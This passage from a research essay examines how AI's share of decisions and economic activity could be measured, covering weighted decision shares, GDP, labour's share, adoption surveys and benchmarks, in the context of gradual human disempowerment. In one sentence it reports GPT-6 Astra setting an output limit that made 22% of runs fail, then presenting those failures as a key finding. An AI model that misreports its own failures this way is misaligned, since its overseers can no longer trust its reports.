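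Platforms fill in the statements themselves, and not always consistently. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records from eight large social media platforms and found many inconsistencies, with the most in X's records. Deleting a shoe advert and suspending a politician's account also each count as one statement.

In lending, people often disagree about who made the decision. Upstart, a US company that arranges consumer loans, reported that more than 90% of its loans in 2024 were fully automated. At an ordinary bank, an employee may approve each loan after looking at a credit score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank could therefore record every decision as made by an employee, even though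 software made many of them under the court's reasoning.

The number of decisions a government automates can be a poor measure of how competently they are made, as an Australian public benefits scheme showed. From 2015 the government used the scheme, called Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Its software divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while receiving unemployment benefit, and could get a demand for repayment. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

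The software made a great many decisions badly for years. Continued payment for AI is evidence of competence only if the buyer suffers when the AI fails. Here the government bought the software, but its errors harmed benefit recipients, so its long use was little evidence of its competence.

### Weighting decisions by consequence

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking major corporate decisions, which avoids giving every small decision the same weight. A more general method is to weight each decision by its stakes:

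AI-run share by stakes = (total stakes of the decisions AI makes) ÷ (total stakes of all decisions)

The table shows an invented retail chain's spending decisions in one month, with money as the measure of stakes.

| Decision | Who decides | Number | Average value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restock a product | AI | 9,900 | $100 | $990,000 |
| Sign a lease or a supply contract | People | 100 | $39,600 | $3,960,000 |
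| All decisions | | 10,000 | | $4,950,000 |

In this chain, AI makes 99% of the decisions by number but only 20% by money at stake. If it took over ten of the large decisions, its share by number would rise from 99.0% to 99.1%, while its share by money would rise from 20% to 28%. The share by money is the relevant measure for the slow-failure scenarios, in which people lose influence over how firms and governments use resources, because it shows that people still direct four fifths of the spending. The share by number is already near its maximum, so it would give almost no warning as AI took over the rest.

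Weighting transactions by value can also raise AI's share. On Forter's network, the average order placed by an agent was worth more than twice as much as the average direct purchase, so agents account for a larger share of the money than of the orders.

Money is a poor measure of some stakes, though. The Robodebt refunds averaged about A$1,500 per debt, which is trivial for a government but serious for somebody living on benefits. Suspending a journalist's account may involve no money. For decisions like these, a better weight might combine the number of people affected, the size of the effect relative to what they have, and how hard it would be to reverse. Any such weights involve value judgements, so researchers should publish results under several sets of weights.

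The method also has to include decisions about rules. The chain's AI may restock a product whenever fewer than 20 are left because a manager chose that number. She could alter thousands of orders by changing it to 30, so she has considerable influence over the 20% of spending that the table assigns to AI. The table would look the same if AI had also chosen the number and set the restocking budget. Payment records and the EU's moderation database have the same gap, because they record individual orders and removals but not who set the rules behind them.

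## Can AI's share of economic output be measured?

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the monetary value of services as different as haircuts, loans and software, so AI's share of GDP could in principle cover every kind of work AI does. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking this share as an indicator of human disempowerment. No statistical agency publishes this figure, because national accounts record what businesses sell and whom they pay, but not whether a person or an AI system did the work.

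### How national accounts record AI

GDP is the sum of value added, which for a business is its sales minus the goods and services it uses up in production. A business that subscribes to an AI service usually counts the fee among the services it uses up, while a household's subscription counts as consumption. If a business builds its own AI system, or buys one to use for several years, the spending counts as investment in software. Coyle and Poquiz note in *Making AI Count* (2025) that the 2025 edition of the international accounting standard makes AI a distinct type of software. This change should eventually show how much countries invest in AI, but not how much AI produces.

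Much AI use has no separate price because it is either free or bundled into products such as Microsoft 365 or a search engine. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for its standard plan.

National accounts divide the income from production mainly between workers and the owners of capital. AI doesn't earn wages, so any income it generates for its owners or users counts as capital income, together with the returns on buildings and machines. Suppose a translation agency sells $1 million of translations, pays its staff $600,000 and spends $50,000 on an AI service. Its value added is $950,000, of which $600,000 is labour income and $350,000 is capital income. Even if AI drafted every translation, the AI company's value added would be at most $50,000, or 5% of the agency's sales. Any further value from AI would go to the agency as profit or to its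 customers through lower prices.

### AI revenue and falling prices

One substitute is AI companies' revenue as a percentage of GDP. Revenue leaves out free use, and it can count the same work twice when one company resells another's AI. Even without these errors, it would measure what customers pay, which can fall while AI does more work.

If the price of AI work falls by 90% and customers buy five times as much, they spend half as much as before (0.1 × 5). The table applies this example to a $10 trillion economy in which nothing else changes.

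| | Year 1 | Year 2 at current prices | Year 2 at year 1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | $100 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Everything else | $9,900 billion | $9,900 billion | $9,900 billion |
| AI's share | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

AI's share either halves or almost quintuples, depending on which prices are used. The last column is closer to a measure of activity, but it requires a price index that tracks the cost of the same work over time. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while its model becomes able to do ten times as much work, the price of that work has fallen by 90%. Coyle and Poquiz explain that statisticians adjust for quality more often in goods with stable, observable features, such as cars. AI services change quickly, and their improvements are harder to observe.

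Recorded output can also fall when AI takes over a job. If a chatbot replaces a $100 consultation with a $1 one, spending on consultations falls by $99, even if the advice is just as good. Coyle and Poquiz give medical triage and legal services as possible examples. GDP may recover once people spend the savings on something else, but that spending won't appear as AI output.

### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as ever. As other work becomes more productive and wages rise, live music becomes relatively expensive. More generally, when some work gets much cheaper, spending can shift towards whatever remains scarce. Farming, for example, is only about 1% of US GDP, although everyone depends on it.

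Whether this happens to AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Suppose the tasks that AI does account for 20% of spending, and their cost falls by 90% relative to other tasks. A standard formula gives AI's new share:

AI's share = 0.2 × 0.1^(1 − elasticity) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1^(1 − elasticity) + 0.8)

| Elasticity | AI's share of spending | AI work relative to other work |
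|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 3.2 times as much as before |
| 1 | 20% | 10 times |
| 2 | 71% | 100 times |

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes an elasticity of 0.5, although published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. At 0.5, AI's share of spending falls by almost two thirds while the amount of AI work more than triples relative to everything else.

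Dependence on AI grows at the same time. If this economy lost its AI and had to do the same tasks at their old cost, its output would fall by about a quarter, even though AI accounts for only 7.3% of spending. The loss would be larger if people had forgotten how to do the work. AI's share of spending may still rise for a while as AI takes over new tasks, then fall as those tasks get cheaper. A falling share could therefore mean that firms have abandoned AI or that they have come to rely on it while paying almost nothing for it.

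### The value of the tasks AI does

A different approach is to value AI's work at what employers paid people to do it before AI. A task then keeps the same weight however cheap it becomes, which avoids both the price problem and Baumol's effect.

A paper by Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic's research institute provides the numbers for a rough estimate. They estimate from observed exposure that, in mid-2026, AI affected tasks making up 14% of US labour, weighted by pay. They assume that people or firms used AI 10% of the time when those tasks came up. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all work. Pay makes up about 60% of output, so this work is worth about 0.8% of GDP.

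The 10% figure is more a judgement than a measurement. Korinek and colleagues started from a survey in which 18% of firms used AI, then chose a lower number because those firms use it for few tasks and only some of the time. Harvard's tracker found that US workers spent 5.3% of their hours using AI in August 2026, almost four times the 1.4% estimate. Those hours include the worker's own part of the job, but the gap suggests that the estimate could be off severalfold.

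Old wages are also a poor guide to the value of work that nobody did before AI. An agent might read every customer review a shop has ever received, which would take a person months. If the shop would have paid only $200 for the results, valuing the work at months of wages greatly overstates its worth.

### From AI's share to a productivity forecast

Economists use similar estimates to forecast total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

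productivity gain ≈ share of activity affected × average cost saving

If AI does 10% of an economy's work at 30% lower cost, the economy can produce the same output with about 3% fewer resources. This estimate multiplies the two percentages, a method that comes from a 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten and works best for small changes.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. He estimated that tasks worth about 20% of GDP were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of GDP. He then multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14% to get the 0.66%.

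A 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model was more than twice as large. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon forecast that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. He started with the same task ratings as Acemoglu but put the exposed share at 40% of GDP, mainly because he included tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of. He also assumed that labour cost savings would grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

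Estimates of the cost saving vary even more. A 2025 Anthropic study concluded that existing models could raise total factor productivity by 1.1% a year if AI spread fully within a decade, as TIME reported. That is about 11% over the decade, or 17 times Acemoglu's forecast. The study based its estimates of productivity gains on conversations with Claude. A year later, Korinek and colleagues started their scenarios with productivity gains about a quarter as large, based on evidence from field trials and leading firms.

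Their three scenarios for the US in 2030 show how much the results depend on the assumptions. In the table, "work done with AI" is the product of the two rows above it, and "work AI does alone" is the part of that work that AI automates.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
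| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Work AI does alone | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Productivity compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI also attracts investment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI.

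Korinek and colleagues describe these as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. The model excludes advances in robotics and any improvement in AI's ability to automate work that comes from research. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

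All these forecasts take AI's share of activity as an input, so they aren't evidence of what that share is. Researchers could in principle estimate the share by dividing an observed productivity gain by the cost saving. But they would first have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects productivity, and statisticians calculate productivity growth as whatever output growth labour and capital do not explain.

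Productivity would also be a poor measure of AI-run activity. In the formula, a 30% cost saving counts the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces her. And if AI ran 30% of an economy at 2% lower cost than people, productivity would rise by only 0.6%, slightly less than in Acemoglu's forecast. A slow-failure scenario could therefore be far advanced before productivity rose much.

### Labour's share of income

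The third substitute is labour's share of income, which statistical agencies already publish. When AI takes over a task completely, the pay for that task becomes capital income, so labour's share should fall as AI-run activity grows.

Labour's share falls by less than the amount of work AI takes over, because new tasks for people bring back some of the pay and Baumol's effect raises spending on the work that people still do. In the substantial scenario, AI does 9% of the work on its own, but labour's share falls by only 3.9 percentage points. In the modest scenario, it falls by 0.6 points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. AI-assisted work may not lower labour's share, because the worker still earns the pay.

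Labour's share also falls for other reasons. The US share fell by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, mostly before current AI existed. Economists' proposed explanations include globalisation, market power and older kinds of automation.

Labour's share of GDP can fall without reducing total labour income. In the extreme scenario, labour receives 45% of a GDP that is 32% larger, so total labour income is about what it would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Pay in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, falls by 31%, while other workers gain. Labour's share is therefore a better measure of how much of the economy's income depends on human work, a concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, than of what AI can do.

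### How many businesses use AI?

Official surveys measure adoption more directly, but they mostly count how many businesses use AI. The US Census Bureau has included AI questions in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023, when 3.7% of businesses reported using AI (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI in "producing goods or services", so a bakery that used AI only for its advertising could reasonably have answered no. The survey then began asking about AI in any business function, and the rate jumped from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (June 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation.

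The table compares surveys and payment records. The latest Census rate comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The payment figure comes from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which appears to use data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. The EU rate comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

| Origin of the figure | What counts as using AI | Period | Share of businesses |
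|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, old wording | AI in producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US Census Bureau, new wording | AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US Census Bureau, new wording | AI in any business function | September to October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Eurostat | At least one AI technology from a list, in firms with 10 or more workers | 2025 | 20% |
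| FRED Blog | Paying for an AI product or service | September 2026 | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | Any AI-related technology, including robotics | 2025 | 78% |

Only the second and third rows show growth on a consistent measure. The US and EU rates aren't directly comparable, because the EU survey leaves out the smallest firms and asks a different question. Goldschlag warns that Ramp's customers don't represent all businesses, so Ramp's index can't establish the national rate.

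Weighting the answers by firm size also changes the result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to Willison's calculation from the survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Surveys of individuals give higher figures again. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may work for firms that answered no because the person filling in the form didn't know about their use.

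Businesses' plans to use AI have predicted later adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and adoption was in line with that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual rate in the autumn was slightly higher.

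Like other adoption rates, these don't show how much work AI does. The Census Bureau's 2025–26 AI supplement asked firms what AI had done in the past six months. Goldschlag reports that AI supplemented employees' work at 44% of the firms using it, and performed tasks that employees used to do at 10%. Of that 10%, 71% described the number of tasks as small. Since 18% of firms used AI, about 1.8% of all firms had handed tasks over to it, and about 0.5% had handed over more than a small number. These figures are nearly a year old and adoption has grown since, but they show how poorly an adoption rate can measure AI-run activity.

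### Is AI visible in productivity or labour's share?

So far, AI has had no clear effect on national productivity. If AI did work worth 0.8% of GDP in mid-2026, as estimated, and made that work 30% to 45% more productive, it would have raised total productivity by about 0.3%. Ordinary fluctuations and later revisions to the data could easily hide a gain that small. Arnon similarly estimated AI's contribution to annual productivity growth at 0.01 percentage points in 2025, rising to 0.09 in 2027.

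Firms may also take time to benefit. Goldschlag describes a study of US manufacturers whose productivity fell after they adopted AI, then improved. They had to reorganise before AI raised their productivity, and national accounts record much of that work as a cost with no corresponding output. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, although most had seen no effect in the previous three.

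There is less evidence on labour's share. Coyle and Poquiz's chart for the US and UK ends in 2023, before most current AI use. Goldschlag cites research on an earlier Census survey in which firms using AI had lower labour shares, higher productivity and higher wages than other firms. But this may be because more productive firms adopt AI sooner, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Tabarrok reports that in the 2025–26 supplement, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% reported a decrease.

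Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted effects fit either something like the modest scenario or the start of a more extreme one, since almost all of the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027. Current national statistics can't distinguish between the two, and they are weak evidence that AI lacks the competence for either.

### What data would help?

The most immediate request is for better data on AI spending. Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to find out which AI services firms buy, since existing surveys usually combine them with other software. The US government plans to ask about AI expenses in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. Results from the 2024 wave came out on 24 November 2026, according to Newsroom America, so the first figures on AI expenses may not appear until late 2027.

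Spending data would still miss changes in how firms work. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Purchase records would have shown factories buying more engines and selling more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting data on how workers spend their time, how long firms take to produce something, and how workflows change. Time records could also help with the price problem, because they measure work without needing a price.

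The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) identifies similar gaps in surveys, which provide little information on which tasks firms use AI for, how intensively they use it, or how much they invest in reorganising around it. The report proposes a frequent "task report", modelled on the monthly US jobs report, to track which tasks people do and which tasks machines do. This would come much closer to measuring AI's share of economic activity than any figure now available.

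Goldschlag's eleven recommendations rely on existing surveys and records. He would put AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year, ask workers about their AI use in the main US household survey, and add occupations to the government's quarterly employment records. He would also have AI companies share data on their business customers with statistical agencies, which could match it to confidential records of those customers' employment and productivity. This could replace the yes-or-no answers in adoption surveys with a measure of how much AI each firm uses.

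Most of these proposals aim to measure AI's effects on jobs and would reveal less about how much AI decides. The Census Bureau's question about tasks that AI performed instead of employees comes closest to measuring AI-run activity, but firms can answer only "a small number", "a moderate number" or "a large number". The responses would be much more useful if the survey also asked what share of working hours those tasks used to take and whether a person still approves each result. Some managers wouldn't know the answers, particularly where AI came built into software they already had.

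## Do economic indicators track the relevant competence better than benchmarks do?

Economic indicators are slow to compile, and most of them can't separate work that AI runs from work that it assists. Benchmarks are quicker and test AI directly. Indicators are therefore worth using to measure aggregate competence only if they reflect something that benchmarks don't.

### What benchmarks leave out

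The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI has also tested whether leading models can do its own employees' work, and the models do much worse on those tests.

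In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards they expect of a colleague. They gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None met the standard, including the two at the top of the index.

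A company that hands a job to AI finds out about failures that benchmarks may not detect. Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, but the company needs to know whether errors are rare enough, or easy enough to spot, that nobody has to check each result. It also has to connect the AI to its records and deal with customers who send the wrong form, problems that benchmark designers either solve in advance or leave out. The company's output also reflects the combined work of several AI systems, older software and staff, which tests of single models don't measure.

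Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, explains that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, particularly in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks therefore concentrate on the work where AI improves fastest, and probably exaggerate its progress in other work.

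### Why indicators lag

The main argument against economic indicators is diffusion lag, since they reflect an ability only once people widely use it. According to Anthropic, economically important technologies of the past took around half a century to spread fully across the US. Using its own records from late 2025, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person could even out across US states in two to five years, about ten times as fast. But it extrapolated this from three months of data and couldn't rule out a much slower pace. Equal use across states also wouldn't mean full adoption, because every state could use Claude for the same small share of its work.

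Economic indicators also depend on price, law and habit, as well as competence. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. If its price halved, people would use it for more of them, even though its abilities would be the same. A law requiring a doctor to sign every prescription would reduce its use without changing its abilities, as would a scandal that made patients distrust AI.

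Economic data do not include capable systems that nobody has deployed. This does not distort estimates of current aggregate competence, which covers only deployed systems. It matters a great deal for early warning, though, because a company could start selling such a system next month.

### Four cases

Benchmarks and economic indicators can each err in either direction, depending on whether AI can do a job and whether anyone uses it.

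| Case | Example | Benchmark | Economic indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and used | Basic charts at Epoch AI | About right, but too low if designers drop solved tasks | About right, but too low if it counts only sales |
| Able but unused | Online purchases by agents | About right | Too low |
| Used but not able | Complex coding at OpenAI | Too high if its tasks are easier than the real ones | Too high if it counts attempts |
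| Able only in combination | Researchers working with AI | Too low | Too high if it credits everything to AI |

Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Removing the task lowers the average score because the remaining tasks are harder. The charts wouldn't appear in sales figures either, because Epoch AI makes them for its own use.

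AI is sometimes able to do a task but is rarely used for it. Agents placed under 1% of orders over the Black Friday weekend, although they could complete a checkout on many sites. This case is the most likely to surprise people, because use can rise to match ability without any further advance in AI.

AI agents can be used heavily even for work they often fail at. At OpenAI, agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of a human researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Agent workdays, like Anthropic's agent hours, include the time agents spend failing.

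An AI may be able to do some work only in combination with a person. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A score for either model alone would leave out the person's contribution, while a record of the finished program might credit AI with all the work. The example is imperfect because comparing two human-AI teams doesn't establish that the AI would have failed alone.

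An indicator that credits AI with the whole result is correct if the combination that produced it consists only of AI systems. Critch's production web requires the competence of such a combination. When people are part of the combination, its competence may disappear if they leave.

### Tests that use real work

Some tests fall between benchmarks and economic indicators. They run under controlled conditions, but they use work that people were paid to do, or they measure difficulty by how long a person needs to finish the task.

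The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that human professionals have already completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Since clients paid for the original work, researchers can also weight the projects by price, so that a $2,000 architectural model counts for more than a $50 logo.

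The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to Import AI (2026). When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score is a poor estimate of what deployed AI can do on average, because most companies don't use the best model at its highest settings for everything.

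GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals compare AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch won or tied just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, the best score in autumn 2025 was 2.5%. The two tests could give almost opposite impressions of the same generation of AI models, partly because many of the freelance projects require 3D models, animation or working applications, while GDPval's tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides.

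Kan and colleagues think a test should not choose its subjects by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing the best models. But GDPval's broader selection is better for measuring aggregate competence, because slow-failure scenarios depend on competence across a wide range of work.

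METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, introduced it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

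chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task, a 50% chance at 12 hours and a 20% chance at 48 hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which probably describes more recent models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few hard tasks. In May 2026, METR warned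 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

The direction and rough speed of METR's time horizon trend are more reliable than any particular horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

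METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Most of the tasks involve software, and all come with clear instructions. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

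### Why users report more success than tests do

In January 2026, Anthropic compared Claude's success rate on customers' tasks with METR's benchmark results. In API traffic, the rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. On METR's benchmark, the 50% point was 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which came out just after Anthropic collected its data. In chat, success fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extrapolate to find the 50% point, which it put at about 19 hours.

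A chat user can split a long job into steps and correct Claude after each one. Suppose Claude succeeds half the time, and a user who spots a failure asks it to try again. If the second attempt is independent of the first and just as likely to succeed, the success rate rises to 75%. The extra 25 points would disappear if the user handed over the job and left, because nobody would notice the failure.

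Users also choose which tasks to bring to AI. If AI can do 40 of 100 tasks and people have a fair idea of its limits, they might bring 35 of those 40 and only 15 of the other 60. AI would then succeed at 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%, though it can do only 40% of the full set. METR avoids this problem by assigning the same tasks to each model. Anthropic points out that selection can also hide progress, because people may bring harder versions of their tasks when a better model comes out. The success rate among users could therefore stay flat while models improve rapidly.

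Records from inside AI companies look much less favourable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

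Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap may come from selection in the opposite direction, since researchers at an AI company have reasons to try agents on problems at the edge of what anyone can do, some of which may be impossible. Longer tasks inside OpenAI also rely on knowledge of earlier experiments, which METR's self-contained tasks don't require. But real companies have many tasks that depend on knowledge of earlier work, so Naam's comparison is good evidence against using METR's horizon to estimate how much of a job AI could run. The 80% figure is also more relevant to AI-run activity than the 50% figure, and even an 80% success rate would be too low for most work that nobody checks.

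### How fast has each measure changed?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose much more in a year than the economic measures did.

| Measure | Late 2025 | 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October) | 41.3% (November) | 38.8 |
| AI's share of new code at Google | 50% (autumn) | 75% (April) | 25 |
| US businesses using AI | 17.3% (November) | 24.6% (September to October) | 7.3 |
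| Black Friday buyers using AI | 50% | 57% | 7 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so it can't go in the same table. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, the five-point jump to 174 equals about four months of progress. Small gaps can be meaningful. GPT-6 Astra was about three points ahead of Fable 5.1, yet Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable model.

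The table's comparison isn't entirely fair, because it pits the best AI model against the average business or shopper. None of the economic rows measures work that AI runs. Purchases made by AI agents come closer, and they grew faster than anything in the table, but from a tiny base.

Economic measures can also stay flat while AI improves because it isn't yet worth buying. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200 or try an AI agent first. The agent costs $20, and checking its work takes $30 of the client's time. If the agent fails, she hires the freelancer. The table gives the expected cost at the three record scores on the Remote Labor Index.

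| AI's success rate | Expected cost of trying AI first | Cost of hiring the freelancer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $245 | $200 |
| 16.1% | $218 | $200 |
| 41.3% | $167 | $200 |

The break-even point is a success rate of 25%. Between October 2025 and July 2026, AI became more than six times as likely to succeed, but this client still had no reason to change anything. By November, she could save money by using it. Her spending record would not have shown the switch coming, but the test scores would have. The scores could also have misled her if her own projects were harder than those in the test.

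### Will the lag get shorter?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, the diffusion lag will remain long, and economic indicators should show AI's effects while there is still time to respond.

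The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

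Outsiders cannot easily check the central estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other laboratories are more cautious. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, but it expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks.

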